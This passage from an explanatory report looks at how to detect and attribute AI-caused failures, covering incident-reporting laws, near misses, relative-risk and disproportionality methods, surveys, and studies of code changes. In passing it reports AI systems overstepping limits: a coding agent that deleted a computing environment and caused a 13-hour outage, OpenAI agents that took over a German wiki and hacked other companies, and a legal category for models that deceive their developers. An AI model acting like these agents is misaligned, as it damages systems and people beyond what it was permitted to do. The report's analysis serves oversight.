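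The cause is much less certain. Agents may have misbehaved more often, or more people may have used them, and the study did not measure use, so its data cannot separate the two. Users may also have posted better evidence. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest qualifying score. If people began to post slightly fuller screenshots, many cases that would once have scored 4 would have been counted as incidents.

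X also gives a skewed sample. Its users include many technology professionals, so coding agents are probably overrepresented. Employees often can't share what happens inside their companies. Still, the search found many small failures that never made the news, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of them. Posts can also appear within minutes of an event, so they resemble emergency-room complaints more than laboratory results.

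One case in the study shows how an AI failure can look like an ordinary outage from outside. An AI coding tool at Amazon Web Services caused a 13-hour outage by deleting a computing environment to recreate it. Engineers could see what the tool had done, but a customer could only have posted that a service was down.

### What the laws require

Mandatory reports could avoid some of these biases, as California's crash reports do. Three laws require reports of AI incidents or soon will. Sidhu and colleagues compare the laws' definitions.

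| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Main duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
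| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | The same | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from a stolen or altered model or from loss of control; a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
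| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The two state laws apply only to the few companies that develop the most advanced models. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) describes the regulation behind the postponement in the first row. The duty to report applies only to systems that count as high-risk, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027. The European Commission has had new powers to oversee developers of general-purpose models since August, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

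Outside analysts can't easily count the reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and that neither state law requires public disclosure.

Two cases in 2026 suggest that the number of reports will also depend on how each company reads the law. In May, OpenAI's agents took over a German programmers' wiki and left about 18,000 messages there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). OpenAI filed a serious incident report, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed, so the case may not have met the definition of a serious incident. Yet OpenAI filed no formal report about a security incident known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé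 un incident de sécurité*, which adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

Lawyers also dispute how far the EU AI Act reaches in cases where agents hacked other companies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered the intrusion at Hugging Face but may not cover future incidents. In November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Formal reports had evidently not given it a reliable count.

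### Would the laws cover routine-looking failures?

AI incident reporting rules would probably cover very few of the AI-caused incidents that look like ordinary outages or fraud. Suppose an AI-written update stops a bank's payments for three hours. The disruption may be serious, but it is not irreversible. The coding tool may not count as a high-risk system, and the company that developed the underlying model may never hear about the failure. A voice-clone scam that costs a customer £2,000 would probably not count as serious harm to property, even if criminals repeated it a thousand times. Both cases fall far below the thresholds in California and New York.

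A high threshold also makes a rise harder to detect. Suppose AI causes 1,000 incidents a year, of which 1% are serious enough to report, and then both numbers double. Here is what an alarm with roughly one false alert per 100 months would do, if incidents are independent:

| What companies report | Usual monthly count | Count that triggers an alert | Chance of an alert in the first month after doubling |
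|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 83 | About 105 | Almost 100% |
| Serious incidents only | 0.8 | 4 | 9% |

If the alarm were based only on serious incidents, it would take about 11 months on average to go off. It might never go off if AI mainly increased the number of small failures.

The obvious remedy is to require reports of smaller incidents. Abraham and colleagues suggest extending the EU's rules to all types of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. In this example, that would mean 100 times as many reports. Sidhu and colleagues warn that more reports could overburden companies and authorities, especially if someone has to read each one. A short form with the date, product, version and type of failure might be enough for counting incidents. A wider reporting duty would still miss any failure that nobody had recognised as AI-related.

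### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as a faulty update that a test catches before release. Near misses are useful for early warning because they are usually much more common than accidents. Sidhu and colleagues report that established high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

Suppose tests at a bank block 200 faulty AI-written changes in a normal month, while 10 others get through and cause failures. If faults become 30% more common, the bank will block about 260 and suffer about 13 failures. An alarm set to give at most one false alert per 100 months would have about a 95% chance of detecting the rise in blocked changes that month, but only about a 7% chance of detecting the rise in failures. If the bank records which tool wrote each change, it can also trace the faults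 directly to AI.

A rise in near misses can also be good news. The bank would block more changes if it improved its tests or if its engineers wrote more code. To tell these causes apart from a real rise in faults, it could divide the number of near misses by the number of changes and keep one set of tests the same from month to month.

EU law does little to make companies share such figures. Hennis notes that the AI Act never mentions near misses. The accompanying Code of Practice for general-purpose models mentions them three times, but only as something developers should consider in their own risk assessments. The AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, and the OECD's hazard category includes some near misses, but both depend largely on news coverage, which rarely includes faults caught in testing.

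Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and Abraham and colleagues suggest going further by protecting firms from liability when they disclose near misses. Medicine has a precedent for accepting reports that nobody has fully verified in Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients themselves report suspected reactions to medicines.

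Near misses would be less informative about fraud, because a scam payment that a bank blocks seldom shows whether AI was involved.

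## How can a rise in failures be traced to AI?

An alert shows that a count is unusually high, but not why. If a bank's failed payments jump from 1,000 to 1,300 a day, the total is the same whether the extra failures come from AI-written code, a fault at a cloud provider or a payday rush. To find the cause, investigators must compare the failures with something else, such as an earlier period, other companies or the software changes that didn't fail.

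### Evidence from weakest to strongest

If failures rise a month after a company adopts an AI coding tool, the tool may be the cause, but so may anything else that changed that month. The cause may also be much older, because faults can stay hidden. The bug behind Microsoft's November 2026 outage had been running worldwide for more than three months, as Woodruff (2026) notes in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*. An analyst who checked only the changes made the week of the outage would have missed it.

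If failures rise only at companies that use a particular AI tool, a holiday or news story that affects everyone can't explain the rise. But companies that adopt AI early may also release software more often or run more complicated systems, and either could cause the extra failures.

When failures rise steadily with AI use, the pattern is hard to explain by coincidence. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, surveyed 3,000 people in 2024. TechTarget reports that each 25% increase in an organisation's AI adoption went with a 7.2% fall in the stability of its releases. DORA measured this differently in 2025, but Google Cloud (2025) reports that higher adoption still went with lower stability. The pattern could still arise without AI causing the failures, if companies in a hurry both use more AI and test less.

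A company can estimate how many failures an AI tool causes by comparing teams that use it with similar teams that don't. Suppose two groups of similar teams each have 20 failures a month. One group gets the tool in March and has 32 failures in June, while the other doesn't have it yet and has 26. Whatever raised the second group's failures probably affected the first group too, so the tool accounts for about 6 of the first group's 12 additional failures. The comparison is most convincing if the company chooses at random which teams get the tool first.

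Comparison groups that don't use AI are becoming scarce. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. According to O'Reilly, the most enthusiastic developers will no longer work without AI, so they can't serve as a control group.

Records of an AI's actions are the best evidence that it caused a single incident. For example, a log may show that an agent ran the command that deleted a database. But these records don't show whether people would have made similar mistakes just as often, so a company that wants to know whether AI raised its total number of failures still needs to compare failures with and without AI.

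### A relative risk of 1.8

Suppose AI writes 40% of a company's software changes but 55% of the changes that cause outages. The relative risk compares how often AI-written and human-written changes cause an outage:

relative risk = (55% / 40%) / (45% / 60%) = 1.8

If AI wrote 4,000 of a company's 10,000 changes and 110 of those caused outages, the failure rate for AI-written changes would be 2.75%. If people wrote the other 6,000 and 90 of those caused outages, the human rate would be 1.5%. At the human rate, the AI-written changes would have caused 60 outages, so the excess is 50, a quarter of the company's 200 outages.

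With 200 outages, the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk runs from 1.4 to 2.4. With 20 outages in the same proportions, it would run from 0.8 to 4.4, so AI-written changes might be safer than other changes.

The calculation also assumes that AI and people do similar work. Suppose people's simple changes cause outages 0.5% of the time and their complex ones 2.5%, and that people make equal numbers of each. The fair comparison then depends on which tasks AI gets:

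| Share of AI's changes that are simple | Outages expected at human rates | Actual outages | Adjusted relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 36 | 110 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 60 | 110 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 84 | 110 | 1.3 |

The first row may be the most realistic. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers mainly gave agents simple, repetitive work, such as documentation, tests and updates to software libraries. If AI gets the easier tasks, a comparison that doesn't adjust for difficulty will make it look safer than it is.

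Unrecorded AI use can distort the result even more:

| What the records miss | Apparent relative risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 |
| Half of all AI-written changes | 1.5 |
| Half of all AI-written changes, except that investigators find every one that caused an outage | 4.9 |
| Half of the AI-written changes that caused outages, and no others | 0.6 |

The third row could describe a company that looks for AI only after something breaks, and so compares a thorough count of AI's outages with an incomplete count of AI's changes. The fourth row could describe a company whose engineers don't admit to using AI when their changes fail.

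### Borrowing a method from drug safety

Drug regulators receive reports of suspected side effects but often don't know how many people took each drug. *Disproportionality analysis* partly gets round this by comparing the share of one drug's reports that concern a given problem with the share for all other drugs.

Suppose a regulator collects these reports about AI coding tools:

| | Reports of deleted data | All reports | Share |
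|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 30 | 200 | 15% |
| All other tools | 40 | 1,000 | 4% |

Tool A's proportional reporting ratio is 15% / 4% = 3.75. A common screening rule in drug safety requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4, which makes a chance result unlikely. Tool A passes easily, with a chi-squared of about 37. Drug regulators treat a pass as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the drug caused the problem.

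The ratio is easy to distort. If a news story about Tool A prompted 30 more users to report old deletions, the ratio would rise to 6.5 without any new harm. It would also rise to about 6.5 if Tool A's maker fixed half of the tool's other faults, because deletions would then make up a larger share of the remaining reports. If 200 more reports of deleted data came in about Tool B, the share for other tools would rise to 20% and Tool A's ratio would fall to 0.75, which could hide a real problem with Tool A.

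Users may also give Tool A riskier work, such as managing databases, just as doctors give some drugs only to very sick patients. The method can't detect a tool that causes proportionally more failures of every kind. If Tool A caused twice as many of each, each kind's share of its failures would stay the same, and so would its ratio. To detect that, a regulator has to estimate use separately from harm, as Mengesha and colleagues recommend.

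### Surveys of companies

The most quoted figures on outages from AI-written code come from surveys by companies that sell software tools. The October 2026 report that Stokel-Walker describes is by Undo, a debugging company. Similar figures appear in Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* and Digital IT News' *State of Code Abundance 2026 Released by CloudBees*. Aikido's *State of AI, Developers, & Security* gives a much lower figure.

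| Company | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Undo | 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies, July and August 2026 | 81% had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months |
| Qodo | 500 engineers and engineering leaders at US companies, March 2026 | 89% had an AI-related production incident; one in four had a complete outage |
| CloudBees | More than 200 technology leaders | 81% had production failures tied to AI-written code |
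| Aikido | 450 security leaders, developers and security engineers in Europe and the US | One in five had a serious incident linked to AI-written code |

Undo's "four in five" therefore includes incidents that were not outages. The share depends heavily on the survey question, and is only about one in four or five when the question is about complete outages or serious incidents.

In all four surveys, respondents reported AI's role themselves, and they may have relied on careful investigations or on impressions. A large company also makes so many changes that it will probably have at least one failure from any common source of code. If all the companies in Undo's survey had the same risk, an average of only 1.7 incidents per company in six months would mean that 81% of them had at least one.

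### Studies of real software changes

Studies of individual code changes come closer to a fair comparison. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed changes to public software projects for 90 days to see how often developers reverted (undid) them. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google researchers could track AI's share of each change while people were still writing it. *AIRA* (2026) inspected finished code for signs that it hides failures.

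| Study | What it compared | How it identified AI's work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 37,623 proposed changes, December 2024 to July 2025 | Labels naming one of five agents | Developers reverted 6.1% to 14.5% of agents' changes, depending on the agent, and 11.5% of people's |
| Tran and colleagues | C++ code, from a set of 3.52 million changes at Google, April 2025 to April 2026 | Automatic records made during writing | AI changes had about 0.9 times as many reverts and 1.3 times as many failed builds |
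| *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* | 2,275 changes by agents and 2,275 by people | Changes that agents had generated | Agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's, or slightly less often |
| *AIRA* | 955 AI files and 955 human files | Files attributed to AI | AI files had 1.8 times as many high-severity warnings |

In Kraishan's data, the differences between agents matter more than the average. Developers reverted about 7.7% of all agents' changes, much lower than the human rate, but OpenAI's Codex made three quarters of the agents' changes. Without Codex, the agents' rate was 13.0%, slightly higher than the human rate. An analyst who knows only that "AI" wrote a change can't see these differences between agents.

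The study identified reverts from messages attached to later changes in the same file, so some of those reverts may have undone a different change. The human changes came only from projects that used agents, while many of the agents' changes came from projects outside the human sample.

At Google, failed builds stop faulty code before it reaches customers. AI-written changes had more failed builds but fewer reverts, which suggests that tests and reviewers caught many of the extra faults. The study is observational, though, and the AI-written changes were larger, with a median of 89 lines compared with 33 for changes written by people.

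Other evidence is mixed. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) cites a study of 470 changes in which AI-written code had 1.7 times as many issues. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) cites an experiment with 151 professional developers that found no significant difference in how easily other people could maintain AI-assisted code.

None of these studies counts outages. Developers may revert a change because they no longer want it, and may fix an outage without reverting anything. *The Acceleration Whiplash* (Faros, 2026) does count production incidents, using data from 22,000 developers at companies that use Faros' software. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Faros reports that incidents per merged change were 242.7% higher in the quarters of highest use.

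That figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merged changes per developer by 16.2%. If these two figures covered the same teams and the teams stayed the same size, incidents per change would have risen by only about 36%. Perhaps the figures cover different teams, or a few extreme teams raised the average.

Faros also measured how many developers used AI tools each week, but not which changes AI wrote. The periods of high use probably came later in the two years, so anything else that got worse over that time would look like an effect of AI. The report includes only measures with a statistically significant relationship to AI use, so the results may look more consistent than they are.

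### How Amazon and its critics explain the same outages

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting to discuss the incidents, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions of the document.

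Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let one engineer's error spread too far. But if the engineer would not have made the error without the advice, AI contributed indirectly. A label on AI-written code would not have revealed this, because a person made the change.

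The OECD's automated news monitor went further than either account. Its *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes the outages to poorly reviewed AI-written code and includes Amazon's cloud services, which Amazon says were not involved. An analyst could therefore count one incident, several or none, depending on the source and the definition.

Amazon also disputes that its AI agent Kiro caused the 13-hour cloud outage of December 2025 by deleting a computing environment. According to GeekWire, the company blamed a user who had misconfigured the access controls. Both accounts could be true, since an agent can delete only what its permissions allow.

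Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying the company had seen no compelling evidence that such incidents were more common with AI tools. This is a claim about rates, so to check it, outsiders would need to know how many changes engineers made with and without AI.

It is also easy to blame AI wrongly. A large outage at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 began when two automated processes interfered with each other and erased an internet address. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) stresses that the published cause was a defect in this automation, not AI-written code.

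### Records that would make tracing possible

| Record | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| Label on every change, showing whether AI wrote all, part or none of it | Do AI-written changes fail more often? |
| Model name and version | Did the failures begin with one version? |
| Identifier for each agent | Which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions? |
| Log of instructions, commands and approvals | What did the agent do, and who allowed it? |

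Labels identifying AI-written code have to cover changes that work as well as those that fail, or nobody can calculate a failure rate. It is also best to add them while the code is being written. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) warns that people and AI often alternate within the same file without marking who wrote what. Tran and colleagues add that detectors of AI-written code work poorly on models and settings they were not designed for.

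Google's records went down to single bytes, so the researchers could measure AI's share of a line that a person had partly rewritten. But their analysis pooled several generations of models, so it doesn't show whether one generation was worse than the others. If failures at 50 banks rose only in changes written by one new version, and stopped when the banks went back to the old version, that would be strong evidence that the new version was the cause.

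Agent identifiers matter most when several agents share an employee's account. Without identifiers, the log would show only that the employee's account deleted a file. If agents start to repair outages, as Hochstein expects, identifiers would also help investigators separate a person's original mistake from an agent's failed repairs.

Full logs can reveal mistakes that a history of finished changes leaves out, such as bugs that the AI or a person fixed before the code was final. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined transcripts of 105 occasions on which Claude generated code for one project, and found that the code itself was wrong on four of them. Sidhu and colleagues would also preserve organisational records, such as who approved a change and what safeguards were in place.

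Tracing a failure to AI also depends on how long a company keeps its logs. With a 30-day limit, any log of how Microsoft's faulty July update was written would have been deleted long before the November outage.

Even complete logs need careful reading. Anthropic engineer Palcuie (2026) says in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that AI is extremely good at searching logs but still confuses correlation with causation. In Undo's survey, 93% of engineering leaders said that an AI hallucination had led someone to misdiagnose a problem. If companies let AI decide which failures AI caused, its misdiagnoses would end up in the incident data.

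### Privacy, cost and evasion

**Logs can expose private information.** A transcript may contain customer data, trade secrets or an employee's questions. Sidhu and colleagues raise this problem and cite research on re-identifying people in supposedly anonymous data. But a company doesn't need transcripts to calculate a relative risk. It can keep a short label for every change and delete most transcripts after a fixed period, storing them longer when a change is linked to a serious failure. Deleting transcripts would still lose some evidence about faults that stay hidden for months.

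Few companies could afford a record-keeping system like Google's, but a smaller one could use a sample. In the example with 10,000 changes, suppose investigators examined the 200 that caused outages and a random 400 of the rest. The confidence interval for the relative risk would run from about 1.3 to 2.6, compared with 1.4 to 2.4 for the full records. Investigators would have to look equally hard for AI use in both groups to avoid repeating the error that produced a relative risk of 4.9.

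**People can avoid labeling their AI use.** An engineer can copy code from a chatbot and submit it as their own. Automatic labels would make this harder, and engineers would have less reason to hide AI use if managers didn't punish them for it. Occasional checks could help estimate how much AI use goes unlabeled. These measures wouldn't work on criminals, who have no reason to label a cloned voice or keep a log for investigators. Labels are therefore much more useful for tracing accidents than attacks.

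### When no log shows an AI acting

AI can also cause failures by changing how much work people have to do. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes studies in which developers released more software with AI but worked longer hours and fixed more problems after release. In Faros's data, the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose by 31% as teams used more AI. A tired reviewer may miss a fault in a colleague's code, and the log of any resulting failure would contain only human actions.

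The relative risk, which is the failure rate of AI changes divided by that of human-written changes, can greatly understate AI's effect when AI also makes human-written changes less reliable. Suppose a company's 6,000 human-written changes normally cause 90 outages. AI adds 4,000 changes, which cause 110 outages. The extra work also overloads the reviewers, so the failure rate of human-written changes rises from 1.5% to 2.5%, and they cause 150 outages. The total rises from 90 to 260, but the relative risk is only 2.75% / 2.5% = 1.1. By that measure, AI caused about 10 extra outages, although there are 170 more than before AI was introduced.

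Comparing whole teams would work better, because it would include every failure, whether a person or AI wrote the change. If similar teams without AI still had about 90 outages, the company would have good evidence that the tool had caused most of the increase. The teams would need separate reviewers, because overloading shared reviewers would raise failures in both groups and make AI's effect look smaller.

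Patches for flaws that AI has discovered are harder to study in this way, since a bank can be affected without using AI. Investigators would have to check whether failures rose most at the banks that received the largest number of urgent fixes. Even that would not show how many of the flaws people would have found without AI.
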